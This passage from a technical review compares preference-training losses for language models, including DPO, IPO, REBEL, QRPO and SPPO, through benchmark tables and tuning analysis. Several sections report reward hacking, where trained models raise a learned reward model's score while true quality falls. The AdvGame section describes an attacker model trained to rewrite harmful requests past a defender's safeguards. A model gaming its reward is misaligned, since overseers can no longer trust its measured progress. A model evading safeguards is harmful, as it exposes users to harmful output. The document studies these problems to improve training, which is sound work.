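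Sun and colleagues used a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. For each of 120,000 prompts, they sampled answers from the fine-tuned starting model, took the highest-scoring answer as preferred and a random one as rejected, and trained for one epoch. The gold judge then compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's, on 1,024 prompts like those in training and on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. Each cell gives the two win rates in that order:

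| Training data | Loss | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs, hard labels | DPO | 70.5 / 71.6% | 81.7 / 82.2% |
| Stored pairs, gold rewards | Graded logistic | 69.1 / 72.8% | 78.7 / 80.9% |
| Stored pairs, gold rewards | Squared | 63.3 / 62.8% | 72.1 / 73.7% |
| Fresh samples, gold rewards | Graded logistic | 78.6 / 77.9% | 85.7 / 85.5% |
| Fresh samples, gold rewards | Squared | 77.9 / 74.8% | 78.5 / 76.1% |
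| Fresh samples, learned rewards | Graded logistic | 57.3 / 58.5% | 52.9 / 52.2% |
| Fresh samples, learned rewards | Squared | 57.3 / 56.7% | 52.6 / 53.8% |

On stored pairs, the squared loss did 6 to 10 points worse than the logistic loss with the same rewards. The gap is well outside the sampling error of about 2 points, although each 70B result comes from a single run. Graded rewards did not help, since DPO with hard labels roughly matched or slightly beat the graded logistic loss. Using four responses per prompt instead of two changed little.

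The tuning favoured the graded logistic loss, because Sun and colleagues could adjust both β and the reward scale for it, while the two act as a single setting in the squared loss. This probably does not explain why the graded logistic loss beat the squared loss, because DPO also beat it with only β to tune. The study compares each method's best checkpoint, so it does not test whether the squared loss degrades less when training goes on too long.

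With fresh samples, the squared loss has the same gradient as RLOO. In Sun and colleagues' learning curves, the logistic loss gained reward faster while its KL divergence from the starting model grew more slowly, so it gave more reward at the same KL divergence. Several squared-loss runs crashed partway through, but none of the logistic runs did. An unbounded gradient could cause such crashes, though Sun and colleagues do not test this.

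These results are hard to reconcile with REBEL's lead of 7 to 8 points over iterative DPO on summaries. The choice of pairs may explain the discrepancy. Two fresh samples from the same model are often nearly tied, and a hard label then counts a tiny difference as a full win, while a graded reward gives it little weight. Sun and colleagues' stored pairs matched the best of several answers with a random one, so near ties were probably rarer. Their online runs can't test this explanation because they did not include hard labels.

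### Reward hacking with a learned reward model

In most applications the true reward is unavailable, so Sun and colleagues also trained a reward model on the preference pairs and repeated the online runs with its scores. The reward model's score kept rising while the gold score fell. This is the clearest case of reward hacking in studies of these losses, because the experiment measured both the optimized score and an independent one.

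Using a squared loss instead of a logistic one did not protect against overoptimization. At both model sizes the two losses ended within 2 points of each other, and neither improved much on the starting model, even though Sun and colleagues picked the best checkpoints with the gold judge. The squared loss has a finite target, but the reward model supplies that target, so the loss cannot correct the reward model's errors. DPO, trained directly on the stored pairs, did far better than either, scoring 82% at 70B compared with about 53% for the other two.

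Gao and colleagues found the opposite order on TL;DR, where every method that used fresh samples and a learned reward model beat offline DPO. Differences in the reward models' accuracy on each task may explain this. Summaries of Reddit posts are also a much narrower kind of text than answers to open-ended chat prompts, so a policy has fewer ways to produce text that the reward model scores incorrectly.

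Win rates rose over repeated rounds when the gold judge itself supplied the rewards. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of the graded logistic loss at 70B, each time using the latest model as the new reference and some new prompts. The win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 79.3% to 92.2% with stored pairs and from 85.5% to 93.8% with fresh samples. REBEL's score on Arena-Hard fell when ArmoRM supplied the rewards and another model judged the answers.

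### A target for each response

Matrenok and colleagues keep the squared loss but drop the pairing. Their method, QRPO, sets a target for the log-ratio of each response separately. Normally this requires Z(x), which nobody can compute. They get around it by replacing the reward with its quantile q, the share of the reference model's own answers to the prompt that score no higher. Quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the original scores look like, so Z has the exact value β(e^(1/β) − 1), and the target is

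log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = q/β − log Z.

At β = 0.1, log Z is 7.7. In one dataset, the preferred answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45, which gives targets of +1.4 and −3.2 nats. Even the best possible answer has a target of only 2.3 nats, or ten times its probability under the reference model. If both log-probabilities fell 20 nats below their targets, the loss on each answer would rise from 0 to 4, whereas IPO's loss would not change. In a training run at β = 0.1, the preferred answers became more likely after an initial dip, and the rejected ones became less likely.

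The study is also the broadest comparison of REBEL with DPO. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models per method, including SimPO, and ranked the preference pairs for DPO and SimPO with the same ArmoRM scores that REBEL and QRPO used directly. They trained REBEL against a fixed reference model, without its usual iterations. Each cell gives the length-adjusted and the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates of the best model:

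| Starting model and data | DPO | REBEL | SimPO | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 / 53.7% | 46.3 / 45.5% | 49.2 / 49.6% | 50.6 / 56.5% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 / 34.3% | 39.5 / 37.8% | 47.0 / 39.2% | 49.8 / 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 / 49.8% | 40.7 / 46.5% | 44.0 / 49.9% | 44.4 / 46.6% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 / 39.0% | 31.5 / 35.5% | 38.8 / 34.8% | 38.8 / 36.7% |

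After length adjustment, REBEL tied DPO in one setting and trailed it in the other three, by 1.4 points in two of them and by 7.3 points for Mistral on UltraFeedback. In that last case, judged quality again differed clearly even though the two models had almost the same length-adjusted ArmoRM score (0.1466 for REBEL and 0.1465 for DPO).

A test on LeetCode problems used no learned reward model; the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. The starting model passed 20.9% on average, SimPO 22.3%, REBEL 26.1%, DPO 30.2% and QRPO 32.7%. Matrenok and colleagues argue that converting pass rates into preferences throws away information, which may explain QRPO's lead. But REBEL also used the pass rates and still did worse than DPO, which was trained only on which program was better, and errors in a learned reward model cannot explain that result.

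Matrenok and colleagues also looked for length bias in the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air. They compared each answer's implicit reward with its length relative to the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Longer answers had higher implicit rewards under DPO, and the trend was equally strong under SimPO, although SimPO's answers were shorter overall. QRPO and REBEL showed little or no such trend. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM's scores contain a length correction and that converting the scores to binary preferences loses it.

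That explanation fits REBEL better than QRPO. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference answer, so every estimate was 0 or 1. This made QRPO's signal as coarse as a preference label, yet the length trend was still absent. QRPO and REBEL also both use a squared loss, which could explain its absence instead. Including IPO, which combines a squared loss with hard labels, would have helped separate the two explanations.

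A model with a flat trend can still write long answers. The Llama model that QRPO trained on UltraFeedback had a win rate of 65.6% before length adjustment and 49.8% after it, while DPO's rose from 34.3% to 39.4%. Since the adjustment lowers the scores of models that write long answers, QRPO's answers in that setting were probably much longer than DPO's.

### Win rates as targets

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO, which regresses onto win rates instead of reward scores. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each answer beats the others. Training then moves β times each answer's log-ratio towards its win rate minus ½. The target for an answer that wins half the time leaves its probability unchanged, and no target log-ratio can exceed 1/(2β)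 nats in either direction.

With one pair and a hard label, the SPPO loss is (a − ½)² + (b + ½)², where a and b are β times the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. This equals

½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)².

The first term is half the IPO loss, and the second penalizes any rise or fall shared by the two log-ratios. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and log-ratios of +2 and −8 nats, SPPO's loss is 0.18, and it rises to 10.6 if both log-ratios fall by another 20 nats. SPPO therefore constrains shared shifts on the stored responses, which IPO does not do. Like QRPO, it constrains other responses only through how the network generalizes.

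If a reward score decides every comparison, an answer's win rate against the reference model equals its reward quantile. SPPO and QRPO then differ only in how they handle Z. SPPO replaces log Z with 1/(2β), which is exact only when all answers win equally often. At β = 0.1, SPPO's constant is 5 nats and QRPO's log Z is 7.7, so SPPO leaves a median answer's log-probability unchanged while QRPO lowers it by 2.7 nats. Gao and colleagues criticize SPPO's constant as a heuristic, and REBEL avoids needing one by working with pairs. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues instead that the distance of SPPO's win rate from ½ is uncalibrated, and adjusts that distance for how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

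Wu and colleagues used SPPO to train Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with preferences from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 11 points, to 28.5% and 38.8% respectively. They also compared SPPO with iterative versions of DPO and IPO. As training optimized for PairRM's score, DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks, while SPPO kept improving. IPO's finite margin target therefore did not prevent the decline. SPPO's advantage could come from its constraint on each answer or from its estimated win rates, which carry more information than the hard labels IPO used.

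## Comparisons on chat benchmarks

Developers often use benchmark scores to choose a preference loss for a chat model. The two broadest sets of scores for DPO and IPO conflict. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that IPO trailed DPO on most measures, while Gorbatovski and colleagues found the two about level in their comparison of eight losses. The results probably differ because the two groups set up IPO differently. The benchmarks' judges also tend to favour long answers, a weakness that matters for overoptimization.

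### Length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with a stored answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and the raw win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it has 500 technical prompts and uses an older GPT-4's answers as the baseline.

If training makes answers longer but no better, a judge biased towards length will still give them more wins, so length exploitation will look like progress. The risk is greater when a similar judge produced the training labels. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so a model that learns GPT-4's bias towards long answers from those labels also scores higher when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge.

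Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues proposed the length-controlled (or length-adjusted) win rate in 2024 to correct for this. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(a + b · tanh(Δ/s) + c · d).

Here Δ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's answer, s is the standard deviation of this difference across prompts, and d is an estimate of how hard the prompt is. The coefficient b measures how much length affects the judge's preference. The length-controlled win rate is the average of this formula over all prompts with Δ set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, with a = 0, b = 0.8 and d = 0, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 65% of the time, and setting Δ to zero lowers this to 50%.

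Some answers are longer because they contain more useful material, and the regression that corrects for length can remove part of the credit for that material. It does not correct any other bias the judge may have, such as a preference for lists and headings.

Two results from Meng and colleagues show how much length control can matter. Their method, SimPO, divides each response's log-probability by its length. When they removed this division, the model wrote long, repetitive text. Trained from the Mistral 7B base model, this version had a slightly higher raw win rate than DPO (13.2% against 12.5%) but a lower length-controlled win rate (11.9% against 15.1%). With the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the logistic method CPO beat DPO on raw win rate (28.8% against 24.9%) and on Arena-Hard (22.6% against 16.3%), but had a lower length-controlled win rate (23.8% against 26.8%). CPO's answers were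 on average 50% longer than SimPO's, and Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour longer answers because it has no length penalty.

### Scores after tuning

Meng and colleagues trained four models. For the two base models, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then ran preference training on UltraFeedback's original pairs. For the two instruct models, they started from the developers' own chat versions. Each chat version wrote five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM, a small preference model, picked the best and worst to form a training pair. They tuned each method and reported its best result.

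Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same base-model recipe for chat. Besides chat and summaries, they trained on mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answers. They summed log-probabilities over tokens for both DPO and IPO.

All scores in the table are percentages. Each of the first four rows lists, in order, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the Arena-Hard win rate.

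| Source | Model | Measure | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, base | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | 15.1 / 12.5 / 10.4 | 11.8 / 9.4 / 7.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | 26.8 / 24.9 / 16.3 | 20.3 / 20.3 / 16.2 |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, base | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | 18.2 / 15.5 / 15.9 | 14.4 / 14.2 / 17.8 |
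| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | 40.3 / 37.9 / 32.6 | 35.6 / 35.6 / 30.5 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Arena-Hard | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, base | Win rate on summaries | 91.2 | 91.4 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Six mathematics tests, average | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B | Six mathematics tests, average | 32.8 | 32.3 |

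In Meng and colleagues' results, IPO trails DPO by an average of 4.6 points on length-controlled win rate, 2.8 points on raw win rate and 0.8 points on Arena-Hard. The gap is smaller on the two measures that do not correct for length, which suggests that IPO's answers were longer than DPO's.

Results for the Llama instruct model support this reading. DPO's answers averaged 1,837 characters, slightly fewer than the starting model's 1,899. Length control raised DPO's win rate by 2.4 points and the starting model's by 0.7, as one would expect from a correction that favours shorter answers. It did not change IPO's win rate. These results therefore give no evidence that IPO's finite target kept answers short. DPO's answers did not grow longer either, whereas Park and colleagues saw length double on summaries.

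On MT-Bench, the ranking of IPO and DPO depended on the judge. For the Llama instruct model, GPT-4 gave IPO 8.3 and DPO 8.0, while GPT-4 Turbo gave both 7.0. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench distinguishes poorly between methods, and they say that small differences in its scores may be random.

The mathematics scores don't depend on a judge who may prefer longer answers. On these, IPO trails by 0.2 points at 7B and 0.5 at 14B, while both losses improve on the fine-tuned models they started from by about 8 points. The summary scores are less informative because most of the eight losses scored above 90%, which left little room for differences.

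### Two results for IPO on the same model

Meng et al. and Gorbatovski et al. both fine-tuned the Mistral 7B base model on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback, but their results for IPO differed. Its length-controlled win rate was 11.8% in the first study and 24.5% in the second, where it was the best of the eight losses. SimPO's was similar in both, at 21.5% and 23.1%.

The two IPO results differ by 12.7 points, nearly four times the margin by which IPO trailed DPO on this model in the SimPO paper. The most likely explanation is that Meng and colleagues ran IPO with a poor configuration, even though they tuned it. A difference in the starting model or the evaluation would probably have changed SimPO's score by a similar amount. Gorbatovski and colleagues also did not start with a stronger model, since theirs scored 6.9% before preference training and Meng and colleagues' scored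 8.4%.

Averaging over tokens may be part of the reason. Meng and colleagues write the IPO loss with summed log-ratios, but they follow the training recipe of Zephyr, whose public code uses TRL. If they used TRL's IPO loss after it switched from sums to averages, the target was in nats per token and their range of β may have missed the useful values. This is an inference from the recipe, and a poorly chosen learning rate could have had the same effect.

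### How tuning changes the target

Gorbatovski and colleagues searched six values of β for each loss on UltraFeedback, from 0.001 to 0.1 for DPO and from 0.0007 to 0.1 for IPO. They combined these with three learning rates for the Llama models and four for Mistral. The best β was between 2 and 10 times larger for DPO than for IPO, but the two coefficients have different meanings. In their notation, IPO's target margin is 1/(2β). DPO has no target, but near h = 0 it acts like a squared loss with a target of 2/β. Converting the best settings to nats gives:

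| Model and data | DPO, best β | DPO, apparent target | IPO, best β | IPO, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 0.05 | 40 | 0.005 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 200 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.003 | 667 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.005 | 400 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 20 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 40 | 0.005 | 100 |

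The targets differ by at most a factor of 2.5 in every row. The search could not have matched them much more closely, because neighbouring values of β were often a factor of five apart. Tuning therefore made the two losses nearly the same where the quadratic approximation holds, which helps to explain why their scores are so close.

On UltraFeedback, the tuned IPO target was 500 nats. With the Llama 8B settings, a margin of 100 nats leaves IPO's gradient at 80% of its initial strength and DPO's at 85%. The losses differ clearly only when margins reach several hundred nats. At 500 nats, IPO's gradient is zero, while DPO's is still at 36% of its initial strength. With 61,135 pairs in batches of 128, training lasted about 480 steps, so many margins may never have grown that large. If so, the finite target had little effect on the IPO model that scored best on a chat benchmark.

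The 7B mathematics model is the exception, because a target of 10 nats is low enough to limit training. IPO scored within 0.2 points of DPO there too, so although the target probably restrained the margins, it barely changed the best score.

The table also shows why advice about IPO's β varies so much. In the study by Devanathan and colleagues, the tuned value was probably about 0.5 with averaged log-probabilities, 500 times the best value here with summed ones. For a 200-token response, that corresponds to a target of 200 nats, within a factor of 2.5 of the target here. Using β = 0.1 with summed log-probabilities would give a target of 5 nats, a hundredth of the best target on UltraFeedback.

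Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, may further reduce the difference between the losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues clip the gradient at a norm of 2. The IPO loss printed in their paper has a derivative of −1,000 at h = 0 when β = 0.001, while DPO's is −0.0015 when β = 0.003. If their code follows that formula, clipping would scale most IPO gradients down to a norm of 2, and the updates would start to shrink only when the gradients from different pairs nearly cancelled.

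### Separate targets for each response

Cal-DPO, one of the eight losses, adds two squared terms to a logistic loss. These terms push the log-ratio of the preferred response toward +1/(2β) and that of the rejected response toward −1/(2β). Unlike IPO, Cal-DPO therefore penalizes a drop shared by both log-ratios. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 15.2% on Arena-Hard, about 4 points below DPO and IPO.

This is weak evidence against such a penalty, because Cal-DPO's best β in that setting was 0.0003, which sets the targets for the two log-ratios at +1,667 and −1,667 nats. The pull towards such distant targets would overwhelm the penalty on both log-ratios falling together by, say, 50 nats.

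Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the result to how a loss treats such shared changes. A loss that scores each response separately also penalizes errors in the average score for a prompt, while a gap-based loss does not. They suggest that this takes up capacity the model could have used for harder pairs. With the 8B Llama, all four gap-based losses did better than all four that score responses separately. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so this split would have a 1 in 70 chance if the grouping made no difference. The results with the 3B model were mixed.

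### Best scores and tolerance for poor settings

A table of tuned scores shows only each method's best score, so a loss that works over a wide range of β can have the same entry as one that works only in a narrow range.

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide a clear example with two other losses, ORPO and ASFT. ORPO compares the odds of the two responses, π/(1 − π), while ASFT uses the same odds but scores each response separately. On summaries, tuned ORPO had a win rate of 90.2% and tuned ASFT had 87.2%. With β fixed at 1, ORPO's win rate was 7.0 points lower, at about 83%, and ASFT's was 43.4 points lower, at about 44%, which widened the gap between them from 3 points to nearly 40.

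There is less published evidence on DPO and IPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged each method's three best settings with Llama 8B and found that the gap-based losses still led. This makes it unlikely that one lucky run decided the ranking, but it is little evidence of how the methods perform with bad settings. For chat models, the comparison by Devanathan and colleagues is more useful because it includes an untuned setting for each loss. IPO lost more than DPO in that setting, though probably because of averaging over tokens.

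Tuning also inflates reported scores if researchers choose settings by the same benchmark they report, as Gorbatovski and colleagues appear to have done with AlpacaEval 2. Each length-controlled score for the 8B model has a standard error of about 0.8 points. If 18 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.5 points above the true level. DPO and IPO had equally large searches, so the inflation should be similar for both.

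Meng and colleagues varied β for DPO and SimPO on the Mistral base model, but not for IPO. In these tests, a smaller β could improve the length-controlled win rate even though it raised the KL divergence from the reference model. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. Gorbatovski and colleagues likewise found that very small values of β worked best for base models.

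Meng and colleagues also experiment with SimPO's margin parameter, γ, which they compare to IPO's target. SimPO uses the loss −log σ(z − γ), where the margin z is β times the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities. This loss keeps falling as z rises past γ, so γ does not cap the margin the way IPO's target does. Increasing γ makes training push harder for a wide margin.

As γ rose, accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell. The preferred responses also became less likely. This supports the idea that pushing for ever wider margins eventually harms the generated text. The experiment did not test whether a squared loss would avoid that harm.

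### IPO in a safety game

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first released in December 2025, argues for IPO and compares it with DPO. Its method, AdvGame, trains two language models together, an attacker and a defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender's safeguards, and rewrites harmless ones to look harmful. The defender tries to deflect the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. A judge model compares pairs of newly generated responses, and the attacker and defender both train on its choices with either DPO or IPO.

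The argument for IPO rests on the bounded preferences it optimizes, but the AdvGame experiments do not measure the predicted advantage over DPO. A test would have to vary β or the length of training and check whether quality falls sooner with DPO than with IPO. AdvGame used β = 0.1 throughout and stopped training after 1,000 steps or 48 hours. Its main results come from the DPO version.

The final scores show no consistent winner. In the table, higher is better for the first three rows and lower is better for the last three, which give the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful response:

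| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | Qwen2.5 7B, IPO | Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 27.6 | 30.7 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 61.3 | 64.4 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 94.4 | 91.6 | 69.9 | 78.8 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| HarmBench, stored jailbreaks | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| HarmBench, GCG attack | 25.3 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 35.3 |

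IPO did better on AlpacaEval 2 with both models. DPO was more resistant to GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a harmful prompt. With Llama, IPO answered more harmless prompts but also complied with more plain harmful requests, so it may have been less cautious overall.

The learning curves for the two losses were similar and stable. If DPO had overoptimized badly within 1,000 steps, its curve should have fallen below the other, unless the judge's rewards did not reflect the decline. Training on fresh responses may also have helped with both losses.

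IPO's target is also uncertain because the printed formulas disagree. The background section gives the usual target of 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. The formula for the defender multiplies the margin by β without changing the constant, which makes the target 50 nats. DPO's apparent target of 20 nats lies between the two, so it is unclear which loss regularized the model more strongly.

Other design choices mattered much more than the loss. AdvGame samples its training responses from a moving average of the model's recent parameters. When the DPO version with Qwen sampled from the latest parameters instead, the success rate of HarmBench's stored jailbreaks rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. Replacing the judge's pairwise choices with separate scores for each response raised the rate from 4.7% to 14.1%, even though the rewards recorded during training looked better. The paper attributes this mismatch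 between rewards and safety to reward hacking, which is easier when the judge scores each response alone.
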